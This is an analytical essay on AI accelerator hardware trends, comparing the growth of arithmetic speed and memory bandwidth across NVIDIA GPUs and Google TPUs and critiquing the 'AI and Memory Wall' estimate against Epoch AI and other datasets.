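The factor of 12 is the product of three smaller factors. Only the first, a factor of 1.5, is ordinary growth from one generation to the next. The V100's general-purpose circuits were that much faster than the P100's because the V100 had more processing units and a slightly higher clock. A factor of two comes from comparing 16-bit arithmetic on the V100 with 32-bit arithmetic on the P100. The remaining factor of four comes from the matrix units, which reached 125 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with about 31 for the V100's general-purpose circuits.

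The following table uses dense rates. The 16-bit figure for the P100 comes from its general-purpose circuits, and the others come from matrix units.

| Accelerator | Year | FP32 peak (TFLOP/s) | Best 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | FLOP per byte, FP32 | FLOP per byte, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 10.6 | 21.2 | 720 | 15 | 29 |
| V100 | 2017 | 15.7 | 125 | 900 | 17 | 139 |
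| A100 40 GB | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 1,555 | 13 | 201 |
| A100 80 GB | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | 2,039 | 10 | 153 |

Machine balance in 16-bit arithmetic rose 4.7-fold from the P100 to the next generation. Over the following three years it rose by only 44% to the first A100, or 10% to the 80 GB version. The total rise from the P100 to the 80 GB A100 was 5.2-fold. Matrix units account for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of 1.3 is the rise in balance calculated from the two chips' general-purpose 16-bit rates.

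In FP32, the balance fell by about a third between 2016 and 2020. The decline began with the P100, whose HBM brought the balance down to 15 FLOP per byte, from 24 on the M40.

The growth rates differ just as much. From the P100 to the 80 GB A100, bandwidth grew 1.7-fold every two years, while arithmetic grew 1.4-fold in FP32 and 3.8-fold in the best 16-bit format. Comparing the P100's FP32 rate with the A100's 16-bit rate gives 5.4-fold. One could therefore use the same two chips to argue that bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic or that it grew much more slowly.

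The A100's matrix units were 2.5 times as fast as the V100's, although its general-purpose FP32 circuits gained only 24%. The A100 had 35% more processing units and an 8% lower clock rate, and each unit could do 1,024 matrix multiply-adds per clock cycle instead of 512. Bandwidth grew nearly as much as matrix speed this time because of the extra memory stack and the two increases in pin rate.

The A100 also made it harder to say what counts as 32-bit arithmetic. Its matrix units accept FP32 numbers but round them to TF32, an NVIDIA format with the precision of FP16, before multiplying. The A100 reaches 156 TFLOP/s in TF32, eight times its true FP32 rate, and NVIDIA made TF32 the default for training. If a dataset records TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic, the A100's 32-bit speed is ten times the V100's instead of 1.24 times, and the 40 GB A100 has a balance of 100 FLOP per byte instead of 13.

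Upgrades within a generation can matter as much as a new generation. NVIDIA's A100 datasheet lists the same peak arithmetic speeds for both memory sizes, so the drop from 201 to 153 FLOP per byte comes entirely from faster memory. NVIDIA rates the V100S, a similar late version of the V100, at 130 TFLOP/s and 1,134 GB/s, or 115 FLOP per byte compared with the V100's 139. A dataset that includes only the launch version of each chip therefore understates the bandwidth available soon after.

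### TPU v2 to v4

Google dealt with the first TPU's memory bottleneck by giving TPU v2, deployed in 2017, four stacks of HBM. Their combined interface is 4,096 bits wide, the same as the P100's. TPU v2 also had to train networks, which generally required floating-point numbers, so the designers switched from 8-bit integers to BF16.

| TPU | Year | Peak (TFLOP/s, or TOPS for v1) | Format | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte |
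|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2015 | 92 | INT8 | 34 | 2,700 |
| v2 | 2017 | 46 | BF16 | 600–700 | 66–77 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | BF16 | 900 | 137 |
| v4 | 2020 | 275 | BF16 | 1,228 | 224 |

Published figures for the TPU v2's memory bandwidth differ. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* (2017) reported 600 GB/s, while AnandTech's *Hot Chips 2020 Live Blog* (2020) reported 700 GB/s from a later Google talk. Google's engineers have written that v2 had 20 times the bandwidth of v1, and that v3 had about 1.35 times the bandwidth of v2. Both ratios fit 700 GB/s better than 600 GB/s.

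From v1 to v2, peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic doubled and memory bandwidth grew about twentyfold. v2 has half as many multipliers as v1, at about the same clock rate, but v1 ran at only a quarter of its full speed, or 23 TOPS, when both inputs were 16-bit integers.

At the same batch size, v2 ran LSTM0, a memory-bound program, 5.6 times as fast as v1, despite its lower peak arithmetic rate. The weights took up twice as many bytes in BF16 as in INT8, so the extra bandwidth could have made the program at most about ten times as fast. The shorter response times allowed Google to use larger batches, which raised the gain to elevenfold.

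With v3, the designers went back to adding arithmetic. They doubled the number of matrix units and raised both the clock rate and the memory bandwidth by about 35%, so peak speed rose 2.7-fold and machine balance doubled. Despite the extra matrix units, the die grew by only 6% on the same manufacturing process, partly because the engineers had learned to lay out the large blocks more efficiently.

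Google was unsure whether the new matrix units in TPU v3 would sit idle waiting for data, so it compared v3 with v2 on six of its applications and five programs from MLPerf, a set of standard machine-learning benchmarks. One application ran 1.4 times as fast, about what the extra bandwidth alone would explain. The other ten programs ran 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast. Google attributed these larger speedups to large batches and ample on-chip memory, which kept the programs' arithmetic intensity high enough to benefit from the new units.

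TPU v4 followed in 2020, according to the dates in TechInsights' *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details*. It had 2.2 times the peak speed of v3 and 1.4 times the memory bandwidth.

From TPU v2 to v4, arithmetic speed grew about 3.3-fold every two years and bandwidth 1.5- to 1.6-fold, close to the 3.0 and 1.6 reported by Gholami and colleagues. All three TPUs used matrix units and BF16, so neither a change of format nor the arrival of matrix units can explain why their arithmetic speed grew faster than their bandwidth. Over the same three years, from NVIDIA's V100 to its 80 GB A100, arithmetic speed grew 2.5-fold in total and bandwidth 2.3-fold.

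The starting points explain part of the difference. TPU v2 had about half the V100's machine balance in 16-bit arithmetic, so Google could add matrix units for two generations before its chips reached the first A100's balance. The series is also very short, with three chips in three years.

### Why logic, on-chip memory and DRAM improved unequally

*Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), by Google's TPU team, discusses the physical causes. The TPUv4i is a version of the fourth-generation TPU for running trained models. Patterson (2021), a member of the team, listed unequal advances in semiconductor technology among the lessons that had changed the team's views.

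The paper compares the energy that components used on 45-nanometre chips with what they used on 7-nanometre chips, several generations later:

| Component | Energy improvement, 45 nm to 7 nm |
|---|---|
| Adders | 2.4–4.3-fold |
| Multipliers | 2.1–3.2-fold |
| SRAM (on-chip memory) | 1.3–2.4-fold |
| Wires, per unit of length | less than 2-fold |
| DRAM | 6.3-fold |

Arithmetic circuits improved more than the on-chip memory and wires that supply them with data, so the team treated these circuits as a relatively minor constraint. This fits the design of v3, whose extra matrix units added little to the size of the die.

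DRAM improved the most, but the figures are for energy, not bandwidth, so they don't contradict the idea of a memory wall. The team attributes DRAM's improvement to HBM, so much of it came from moving the memory into the processor's package, which v2 had already done. Access to main memory also used a lot of energy to begin with. Google's 2019 tutorial put it at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, hundreds of times the energy of a register access.

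The slow progress of SRAM matters because keeping the weights on the chip is the obvious way to avoid main memory. TPU v1's largest on-chip buffer held 24 MiB and took up almost a third of the die. CNN1, the largest of the six applications Google tested on it, had 100 million weights, which would take up about 100 MB even at one byte each.

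## 2021 to 2024: the estimate of threefold against 1.6-fold every two years

From TPU v2 to v4, Google's chips grew at close to the rates that people now quote for the whole industry. Those rates come from *AI and Memory Wall*, which Gholami and colleagues first published as a blog post on 29 March 2021 and later turned into a 2024 paper for the journal IEEE Micro. They compared the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware with the bandwidth of its main memory and of its interconnects, the links that carry data between chips. The paper gives each growth rate both as a multiple per two years and as a total over 20 years:

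| Quantity | Multiple per two years | The same, compounded over 20 years | Published 20-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0 | 59,049 | 60,000 |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6 | 110 | 100 |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4 | 29 | 30 |

The two sets of figures agree to within rounding. A rate that rounds to 1.6 can be between 1.55 and 1.65, which over 20 years gives between 80-fold and 150-fold growth.

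Machine balance, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth, therefore grew 1.875-fold every two years. At that rate, it doubled about every 2.2 years and rose more than 500-fold in 20 years. The ratio of arithmetic speed to interconnect bandwidth grew faster, doubling every 1.8 years.

The estimate has been repeated widely, often without its source. d-Matrix, a company that makes AI chips, attributes the same threefold and 1.6-fold figures to "industry benchmarks" in its article *Blazing the Trail Toward More Scalable, Affordable AI with 3DIMC*. Gholami and colleagues got them by drawing lines through the peak speeds of ten chips and the bandwidths of six types of memory, not by running a benchmark.

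### The points and the fitted lines

The plot includes these products:

- **Arithmetic:** the R10000 (a 1990s processor), Pentium II Xeon, Itanium 2, GTX 580, K40, KNL (a later Xeon Phi), TPU v3, A100, TPU v4 and H100.
- **Memory:** GDDR3, GDDR4, GDDR5, HBM, HBM2 and HBM2E.
- **Interconnect:** versions 1.0a, 2.0, 3.0 and 5.0 of PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in cards, and versions 1.0 and 4.0 of NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection between GPUs.

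Gholami and colleagues calculated every rate by linear regression on the points in the graph. For exponential growth, this means fitting a straight line to the logarithm of speed:

log₁₀(speed) = *a* + *b* × year

The multiple per two years is then 10 to the power 2*b*. A slope of about 0.24 gives a multiple of 3.0.

"AI and Memory Wall" expresses arithmetic speed relative to the R10000 processor, because Yann LeCun's team had used a system with that processor to report the cost of training LeNet-5, a 1998 neural network that reads handwritten digits. Dividing every speed by the same number does not change the growth rate.

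The 20-year totals seem to be the fitted rates compounded over ten two-year periods, not the ratio between the first chip and the last. LeNet-5 and the H100 are 24 years apart, and tripling every two years for that long would give 530,000-fold growth, not 60,000-fold.

The fits are hard to check because Gholami and colleagues did not include chip speeds or memory bandwidths in their public data repository. It lists only the parameters, training operations and memory needs of about two dozen neural networks, so anyone who wants to repeat the hardware regression has to choose the figures for each chip.

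The arithmetic line includes the H100, which came out in 2022, so it was updated after the blog post. The memory line stops a generation earlier, with no point for HBM3, the memory on the H100.

### Chips and formats on the arithmetic line

The paper doesn't give the number format of any of the ten arithmetic points. The formats can't all be the same, because Google rates TPU v3 and v4 in BF16, which the processors of the 1990s did not have. The choice of format matters a great deal for the newer GPUs, since the 16-bit ratings of the A100 and H100 are about 15 times their FP32 ratings.

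Gholami and colleagues credit 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold increase in hardware speed. Dividing the 60,000-fold rise by ten leaves 6,000-fold, or 2.4-fold every two years. This correction is rough, because a regression depends on more than the end points, but it suggests that a series limited to one number format would have grown noticeably more slowly than threefold every two years.

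The type of chip also changes along the line, from general-purpose processors to a graphics card and then to accelerators built largely around matrix units. Some of the growth therefore came from buyers moving to chips that devote more of their area to arithmetic.

One other estimate from the same period is close to the threefold rate, but it depends on which number formats are compared. Narayanan, Gale and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, put the growth in peak speed at roughly tenfold in four years, or 3.2-fold every two years. They used only the P100, V100 and A100, and growth from the P100 to the A100 ranges from 1.4-fold to 5.4-fold every two years, depending on the formats. *Tearing Down the Memory Wall* (2020) reports almost 30-fold growth in four years, which corresponds to the highest of these rates.

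### Memory generations and the bandwidth of a whole chip

The graph's arithmetic line plots chips, while its memory line plots generations of memory. This could understate bandwidth growth, because an accelerator has several stacks of HBM and its maker can add more. It is unclear from the text and caption whether a point stands for one memory chip, one stack or all the memory on a card.

For HBM, it doesn't matter much. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists the highest bandwidth per stack in each generation and the number of stacks on NVIDIA's GPUs. The table below compares these figures with the ratings of actual GPUs. The first row uses AMD's Radeon Fury, an early GPU with HBM, from the Stanford CS149 lecture slides (2025).

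| Memory (year introduced) | Highest bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | GPU | Stacks | Rated bandwidth of the GPU (GB/s) | Share of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (2013) | 128 | Radeon Fury | 4 | 512 | 100% |
| HBM2 (2016) | 307 | V100 | 4 | 900 | 73% |
| HBM2E (2019) | 461 | A100 80 GB | 5 | 2,039 | 88% |
| HBM3 (2022) | 819 | H100 | 5 | 3,350 | 82% |

Bandwidth per stack rose 6.4-fold from the first row to the last, and bandwidth per GPU rose 6.5-fold. The two figures are close because the H100 has an extra stack but runs its memory below that generation's highest speed, which almost offsets the gain.

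The growth rates still differ a little, because the Fury came out two years after the first HBM. Bandwidth per stack grew 1.5-fold every two years and bandwidth per GPU grew 1.7-fold. Gholami and colleagues' estimate of 1.6-fold lies between them. Leaving out HBM3 also made little difference, since growth per stack was 1.5-fold every two years whether the series ends in 2019 or 2022.

A more serious problem is that the two lines start from different machines. The arithmetic line begins with processors that used ordinary computer memory, while the memory line begins with GDDR3, a fast memory for graphics cards. GPUs have much faster arithmetic and much more bandwidth than general-purpose processors. Switching to them raises the arithmetic line, but the memory line leaves out most of the gain in bandwidth.

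The size of this effect can be estimated by comparing whole chips. *The memory performance gap* gives Intel's Pentium Pro of 1996 a peak of 0.2 GFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 0.52 GB/s. The H100, released 26 years later, has 6,400 times the bandwidth, so bandwidth grew 2.0-fold every two years. At 1.6-fold every two years, it would have grown only 450-fold. Arithmetic speed grew 3.3-fold every two years if the H100's 16-bit matrix rate is used, so machine balance doubled every 2.7 years, compared with every 2.2 years under the estimate of threefold against 1.6-fold. With the H100's FP32 rate, it doubled every 4.6 years. These figures depend on only two chips, but they compare arithmetic and bandwidth on the same hardware.

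The estimate of 1.6-fold fits computers that stayed with general-purpose processors very well. From the Pentium Pro to AMD's EPYC 9755 of 2025, the memory bandwidth of one processor grew 1,108-fold, or 1.6-fold every two years.

*Easy Acceleration with Distributed Arrays* (2025) reports memory bandwidth measured with the STREAM Triad benchmark on machines of different ages, most of them at MIT's SuperCloud computing centre. The bandwidth of a single node (one server) rose 100-fold in 20 years, the same total that Gholami and colleagues published. The bandwidth available to a single core rose only tenfold, so much of the gain came from putting more cores, and presumably more memory channels, in each node. The bandwidth of nodes with GPUs grew faster, rising fivefold in five years, or 1.9-fold every two years.

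### The interconnect line

The interconnect rate of 1.4 also has some independent support. *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* reports growth of about 20% a year, or 1.44-fold every two years, for the networks that join a supercomputer's nodes.

The line fitted by Gholami and colleagues combines two interconnects, NVLink and PCIe, with very different speeds. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, NVLink on the H100 has seven times the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0. Both are among the newest points on the graph, so the slope depends partly on how many points of each kind the graph includes. A buyer who moved from PCIe to NVLink would have seen faster growth in bandwidth than one who stayed with PCIe.

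### Estimates that keep to one number format

Ma and Patterson compared NVIDIA's GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic from 2012 to 2022. Peak speed rose 80-fold and bandwidth 17-fold.

In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) fitted separate trends for each number format to NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025. They found doubling times of 1.43 years for FP16, 1.67 years for FP32 and about 3.3 to 3.4 years for memory bandwidth. They also criticized "Huang's law", a popular estimate of GPU progress that switches from FP16 to FP4 partway through, for giving a rate nearly double their own.

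The table converts these results to the same units. The last column gives the time in which machine balance doubles.

| Comparison | Arithmetic, per two years | Bandwidth, per two years | Balance doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 years |
| Pentium Pro to H100, 16-bit matrix rate | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 years |
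| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 years |
| Ma and Patterson, 64-bit | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.5 years |
| Pentium Pro to H100, FP32 rate | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.6 years |
| Pentium Pro to EPYC 9755 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.1 years |

Gholami and colleagues' estimate gives the shortest doubling time, although Del Sozzo and colleagues' FP16 trend comes close. Gholami and colleagues' bandwidth rate is towards the low end of the range of the other estimates. Their arithmetic rate is higher than all but one of the others, and that one also compares an old processor with a 16-bit matrix rate.

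Even a series that tracks a single number format can include the arrival of matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues count matrix units together with general-purpose circuits because AI programs use matrix units. Partly for this reason, their FP16 growth rate is much higher than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also found slower growth in bandwidth.

The threefold rate therefore reasonably describes how much faster the best available hardware became for neural networks, including the gains from narrower formats and new types of chip. It overstates how fast arithmetic speed grew in any one format.

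### The authors' conclusion and its limits

Gholami and colleagues concluded that memory, not arithmetic, had become the main bottleneck for AI, particularly for running trained language models. They repeated a 1995 argument by Wulf and McKee. Suppose a program finds 80% of its data in the cache and fetches the other 20% from DRAM. If each fetch takes more than five clock cycles, the program spends on average more than one cycle per operation waiting for DRAM, and faster arithmetic cannot make up for that. The argument concerns latency, which has improved even more slowly than bandwidth.

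They also compared the growth of hardware with that of the largest language models. Between 2018 and 2022, the arithmetic needed to train leading models grew 750-fold every two years and their number of parameters 410-fold, while the memory capacity of one accelerator only doubled. At those rates, holding the largest model in memory would require about 200 times as many accelerators every two years. Splitting a model across many chips also makes its speed depend on interconnect bandwidth, which has grown more slowly than either arithmetic or memory bandwidth.

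The authors recommended that training programs discard some intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can cut memory use by up to a factor of five for about 20% more arithmetic. They also recommended storing trained models in four-bit integers, which can make them up to eight times smaller and faster. They suggested that chip designers accept a lower peak speed in exchange for better caches and more DRAM.

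The paper's only direct evidence that memory limits real programs is a test of BERT and GPT-2 with a batch size of one. The authors acknowledge that the result may not apply to large batches or to reading long documents.

The arithmetic data also end with the H100, so the estimate includes no chips from 2025 or 2026. The next generation, which NVIDIA introduced in 2024, already departed from the trend. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the growth from the A100 to the B200, a GPU of that generation, at about sevenfold for BF16 arithmetic and fourfold for bandwidth. Machine balance therefore rose about 1.75-fold in roughly four years, half the 3.5-fold increase that the rates of Gholami and colleagues would predict.

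## The accelerator databases and their slower rates

Gholami and colleagues fitted their trend lines to ten chips and six types of memory. Larger datasets show slower growth. In 2023, Epoch AI analyzed two, one of almost 2,000 GPUs and one of 47 accelerators. In both, peak 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled every 3.6 to 4.1 years. At those rates, machine balance would rise three- to fourfold in ten years. At the rates Gholami and colleagues found, with arithmetic speed growing threefold and bandwidth 1.6-fold every two years, it would rise 23-fold over the same period.

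### A collection of almost 2,000 GPUs

The larger collection originated with researchers at Northeastern University who wanted to know whether Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistor counts, still held. For *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) collected data on all the Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips they could find that had been released since the start of 2000, a total of 2,102 CPUs and 1,929 GPUs. The data came from the makers' websites and two public reference sites, TechPowerUp and WikiChip.

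The 2019 paper has no trend for memory bandwidth, but Epoch AI fitted one to a dataset based on the paper's data. Epoch AI's dataset covers 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, so it must include cards released after the paper.

Sun and colleagues calculated peak speed from each chip's base clock, because a chip cannot run at its higher boost clock all the time. NVIDIA's ratings use the boost clock. Epoch AI lists the A100's base clock as 1,095 MHz and its boost clock as 1,410 MHz, so the chip's peak speed is 22% lower under Sun and colleagues' 2019 method. Using the base clock lowers the growth rate only if the gap between the two clocks widened over the years.

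They also counted only one chip on cards that carry several, such as NVIDIA's K80. Epoch AI appears to count both of the K80's dies in its set of 47 accelerators, since it gives the card's die area as 1,122 square millimetres and the manufacturing limit for a single die as 858. Counting only one die cuts the card's arithmetic speed and bandwidth in half, which leaves its machine balance the same but changes its position on each growth curve.

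FP32 is the only practical format for comparing such a mixed collection. According to Sun and colleagues, gaming GPUs usually have 32 single-precision units for every double-precision unit, while GPUs for scientific computing usually have two. A 64-bit trend would depend heavily on which kind of card came out in a given year. Makers only began to publish 16-bit speeds for some accelerators in 2014.

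The two groups disagree about what made GPUs faster. Sun and colleagues called higher clock speeds the most important factor, because clocks had tripled from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. Epoch AI considers clock speed a minor factor, and its figures support this. Performance that doubles every 2.3 years grows 92-fold in 15 years. Clock speeds rose only about fourfold over a slightly longer period, which leaves a factor of 23 for everything else. The number of cores doubled every 3.4 years, which amounts to 21-fold growth in 15 years and explains nearly all of the rest.

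### The 2023 fits and their intervals

For the smaller dataset, Epoch AI chose chips that researchers commonly used in notable machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. The dataset includes Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, but also gaming cards such as the GeForce RTX 4070 and AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. The figures come from the makers' specification sheets, and the matrix rates are for dense arithmetic.

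| Quantity | Doubling time (years) | 90% interval | Number of accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP32 speed | 2.3 | 2.1–2.6 | 45 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 | 3–5 | 47 |
| Memory capacity | 4 | 3–6 | 47 |
| Transistors | 2.9 | 2.5–3.3 | 42 |
| Peak FP32 speed per watt | 3.0 | 2.7–3.3 | 43 |

The bandwidth figure in the same study's summary is 4.1 years. For the 1,948 general GPUs, Epoch AI reports doubling times of 3.64 years for bandwidth and 3.04 years for capacity, without intervals. Machine balance therefore doubled about every 5.2 years among the machine-learning accelerators and about every 6.2 years among GPUs in general.

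Epoch AI did not fit a trend for matrix units because it considered the sample too small for a reliable estimate. Only eight of the accelerators had a 16-bit matrix rate, and only seven had one for TF32.

The intervals come from a method called bootstrapping. For bandwidth, it works as follows:

1. Draw 47 chips at random from the 47 in the dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some chips come up several times and others not at all.
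2. Fit an exponential trend to this new sample and note its doubling time.
3. Do this 1,000 times.
4. Sort the 1,000 doubling times and discard the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The interval runs from the smallest remaining value to the largest.

A wide interval means the result depends heavily on which chips are in the sample. The method cannot detect a problem that affects the whole dataset, such as the decision to compare everything in FP32. It also treats each chip as an independent observation, although several may be versions of one design, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

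Even so, the intervals help show how much of the disagreement with Gholami and colleagues could be due to chance. Epoch AI also gives the bandwidth trend as tenfold growth every 14 years, with an interval of 11 to 17, which is less affected by rounding. That is 1.3- to 1.5-fold growth every two years, so the 1.6-fold growth Gholami and colleagues report is only just outside the interval. The interval for FP32 speed is 1.7- to 1.9-fold growth every two years, far below their threefold. A different sample of chips could plausibly remove most of the disagreement about bandwidth, but not the one about arithmetic.

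Epoch AI did not calculate an interval for the ratio. Combining the fastest arithmetic growth in its intervals with the slowest bandwidth growth gives a doubling of machine balance every 3.6 years. That is still much slower than the 2.2 years implied by threefold growth in arithmetic and 1.6-fold growth in bandwidth every two years. The opposite combination gives almost 20 years. Neither combination is likely, because chips with fast arithmetic also tend to have fast memory, so a sample that raises one estimated growth rate will usually raise the other.

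### The current database

Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024) documents a larger database that has since replaced the set of 47. The database started with just over 100 accelerators and now has more than 180. A chip qualifies if someone used it to train a notable AI model, or if its description, number formats or product family make clear that it was built for machine learning.

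The database has separate columns for general-purpose 64-, 32- and 16-bit speeds, for TF32 and 16-bit matrix speeds, and for three sizes of integer. Another column, "ML OP/s", gives each chip's highest speed in any format of eight bits or more. A trend fitted to that column would be a best-format series, because the fastest format differs from chip to chip.

The memory columns list capacity, bandwidth, clock rate and interface width, so users can check a bandwidth entry against the clock rate and width. Many cells are empty, though, because Epoch AI relies mainly on datasheets and makers don't publish every figure.

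How the database counts versions of a chip can also affect a fit. The table Epoch AI publishes with its graph of peak speeds has ten entries for the V100 and one for the TPU v2, so an ordinary regression gives the V100 ten times as much weight. Yet the V100 is a single design from 2017, and its entries differ mostly in memory size and in how the card connects to a server.

The growth rates also depend on release dates, which Epoch AI defines as the first day on which someone could buy, rent or use the hardware, not counting pre-orders. But its table dates NVIDIA's B200 to 18 March 2024 and the H200, an H100 with more memory, to 18 November 2024. In the notes to its estimate of total memory bandwidth sold, Epoch AI says the H200 came first, going into mass production in mid-2024 and filling a gap while shipments of the B200's generation were late. Moving the B200 to the end of 2024 would lengthen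 the doubling time of 16-bit matrix speed, measured from the V100 to the B200, from 1.6 to 1.8 years.

### The 16-bit rate of 36% a year

In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) used the newer database to estimate that 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 36% a year, or 1.85-fold every two years. The 32-bit trend was similar. This seems surprising at first, because if 16-bit arithmetic grew no faster than 32-bit, number formats could hardly explain why Gholami and colleagues got a much higher rate.

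The 16-bit series grows more slowly because it mostly leaves out matrix units. Epoch AI defines its FP16 column as the speed of general-purpose circuits and lists matrix speeds in a separate column. The FP16 column therefore gives the A100 as 78 TFLOP/s instead of its matrix speed of 312, and the main H100 as about 130 instead of 990. From the P100 to the H100, speed in this column grew about sixfold in six and a half years, or 33% a year, which is close to Rahman's rate.

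For some newer chips, however, the same column contains matrix speeds. It lists the B200 at 2,200 TFLOP/s, the same figure as in the matrix column. This makes the B200 look 17 times as fast as the H100, although its matrix units are only about 2.2 times as fast. The entry for AMD's MI300X has the same problem. The column also lists the PCIe version of the H100 at 200 TFLOP/s, more than the main version, although the PCIe version is slower in every other format in the table.

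The 36% rate therefore mixes the speeds of general-purpose circuits and matrix units. The misplaced matrix speeds raise the rate because they belong to recent chips, while the many slower cards in the series lower it. From the V100 in 2017 to the B300 in 2025, 16-bit matrix speed rose about 21-fold, or 45% a year. That is 2.1-fold every two years, faster than Rahman's estimate but well below threefold.

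Epoch AI gave a third rate when it announced the database. It estimated that "raw" operations per second grew around 20% a year, excluding gains from matrix units and narrower formats, but did not say which number format or chips the figure was based on. At that rate, arithmetic would have grown only slightly faster than bandwidth, which rose 18% a year in the 2023 fit.

### Where the threefold rate gets its extra growth

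The difference between threefold and 1.8-fold growth in arithmetic comes mainly from number formats and starting points. If FP32 speed doubles every 2.3 years, it rises about 410-fold in 20 years. The H100's matrix units are about 15 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as its general-purpose circuits are in FP32, so switching to the 16-bit rate at the end of the period brings the total to about 6,200-fold.

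Gholami and colleagues reported a total increase of 60,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about ten unexplained. Their trend line starts with general-purpose processors from the 1990s, while Epoch's dataset starts in 2010 and covers only GPUs and similar accelerators. Sun and colleagues found that GPUs were generally about ten times as fast as general-purpose processors at 32-bit arithmetic, so the switch to GPUs would account for the missing factor.

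The calculation fits better than it should, because the gap between processors and GPUs varies. In 2019, for example, Intel's Xeon Platinum 9282 had more than half the V100's 32-bit speed. Still, the calculation connects the two estimates without assuming any unexplained acceleration in chip design.

The discrepancy is smaller for bandwidth. At Epoch's rate, bandwidth grows about 29-fold in 20 years, while Gholami and colleagues published a figure of 100-fold. Their memory line ends with three generations of HBM. Epoch's dataset includes gaming cards up to 2023, and NVIDIA leaves HBM out of its gaming GPUs to save costs.

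Recent gaming cards can raise the FP32 trend while their cheaper memory holds the bandwidth trend down. Epoch AI's table gives the GeForce RTX 4090 and the H100 the same release date in September 2022. The RTX 4090 reaches 83 TFLOP/s in FP32 and the H100 only 67, but the H100 is three times as fast in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. Including gaming cards therefore makes machine balance appear to grow faster in FP32 than it would among data-centre chips alone.

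Bandwidth grew slightly faster among the 1,948 general GPUs, few of which were data-centre chips, than among the 47 accelerators, so GDDR bandwidth does not inherently grow slowly. The accelerators' rate is probably lower because some of them moved to HBM while others stayed with GDDR, and the fitted line runs between the two groups.

### Data-centre chips with HBM alone

Five NVIDIA data-centre accelerators, all with HBM, provide a small test of this explanation: the P100, the V100, the 40 GB and 80 GB versions of the A100, and the main version of the H100. The fits below use NVIDIA's dense ratings and Epoch AI's release dates. Each fit is the same kind of regression that Gholami and colleagues used, with every chip weighted equally.

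| Chips and format | Arithmetic, per two years | Bandwidth, per two years | Machine balance doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five HBM chips, FP32 | 1.6 | 1.6 | no growth |
| Five HBM chips, best 16-bit rate | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 years |
| The four with matrix units, 16-bit matrix rate | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.4 years |
| Epoch AI, FP32 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 5.2 years |

Bandwidth grew 1.6-fold every two years, matching the estimate by Gholami and colleagues. Arithmetic growth nearly matches their estimate, at 2.8-fold every two years, but only when the series starts with the P100, which had no matrix units, and uses each chip's best 16-bit rate. Without the P100, arithmetic growth falls to 2.1-fold, and machine balance takes more than twice as long to double.

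On the same chips, FP32 arithmetic and memory bandwidth grew at the same rate, so there is no memory wall in FP32. This is consistent with the idea that gaming cards contributed to the widening ratio in Epoch's data. But the equal growth depends a good deal on the H100, whose FP32 speed was more than three times the A100's. Without the H100, FP32 speed doubles only every 5.8 years, and machine balance falls.

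Five chips from one company are too few to establish a general growth rate. Google's TPUs, for example, also used the same number format and the same kind of memory from v2 to v4, and their machine balance roughly tripled in three years.

A proper fit would need the same treatment for every data-centre chip in the database. Epoch AI's database has no column for memory type, so someone would have to label the chips. The interface width could help, since HBM interfaces are much wider than GDDR ones. Chips that rely on on-chip memory would have to be left out or fitted separately. Groq's LPU, for example, has no HBM and reads from its SRAM at roughly 80 TB/s, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. That is about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth, but the SRAM holds only hundreds of megabytes.

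The fit should also use the matrix column for all chips and include one entry per design, or at least give less weight to versions of the same design. Ideally, it would fit the ratio directly, chip by chip, and the bootstrap would resample whole product families. The interval would then reflect the number of independent designs rather than product names.

### 64-bit estimates and the price of bandwidth

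Ma and Patterson compare the 64-bit arithmetic speeds of NVIDIA GPUs from 2012 to 2022, which avoids the change from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. They report that arithmetic speed rose 80-fold and bandwidth 17-fold, or 55% and 33% a year. The bandwidth rate is unusually high, almost twice Epoch's 18%. They do not name the chips or cite a source for the figures. If the last chip was the main version of the H100, the first had a bandwidth of about 200 GB/s.

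Arithmetic speed per unit of bandwidth grew 4.7-fold in ten years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that among NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, 64-bit speed per unit of bandwidth rose only 7.3% a year, which would double it in ten years. They fitted a line to many GPUs released over almost two decades, whereas the 80-fold and 17-fold figures compare the start and end of one decade. 64-bit speed varies widely with the market a GPU is meant for, so the choice of the first and last chip can easily change the result by a factor of two.

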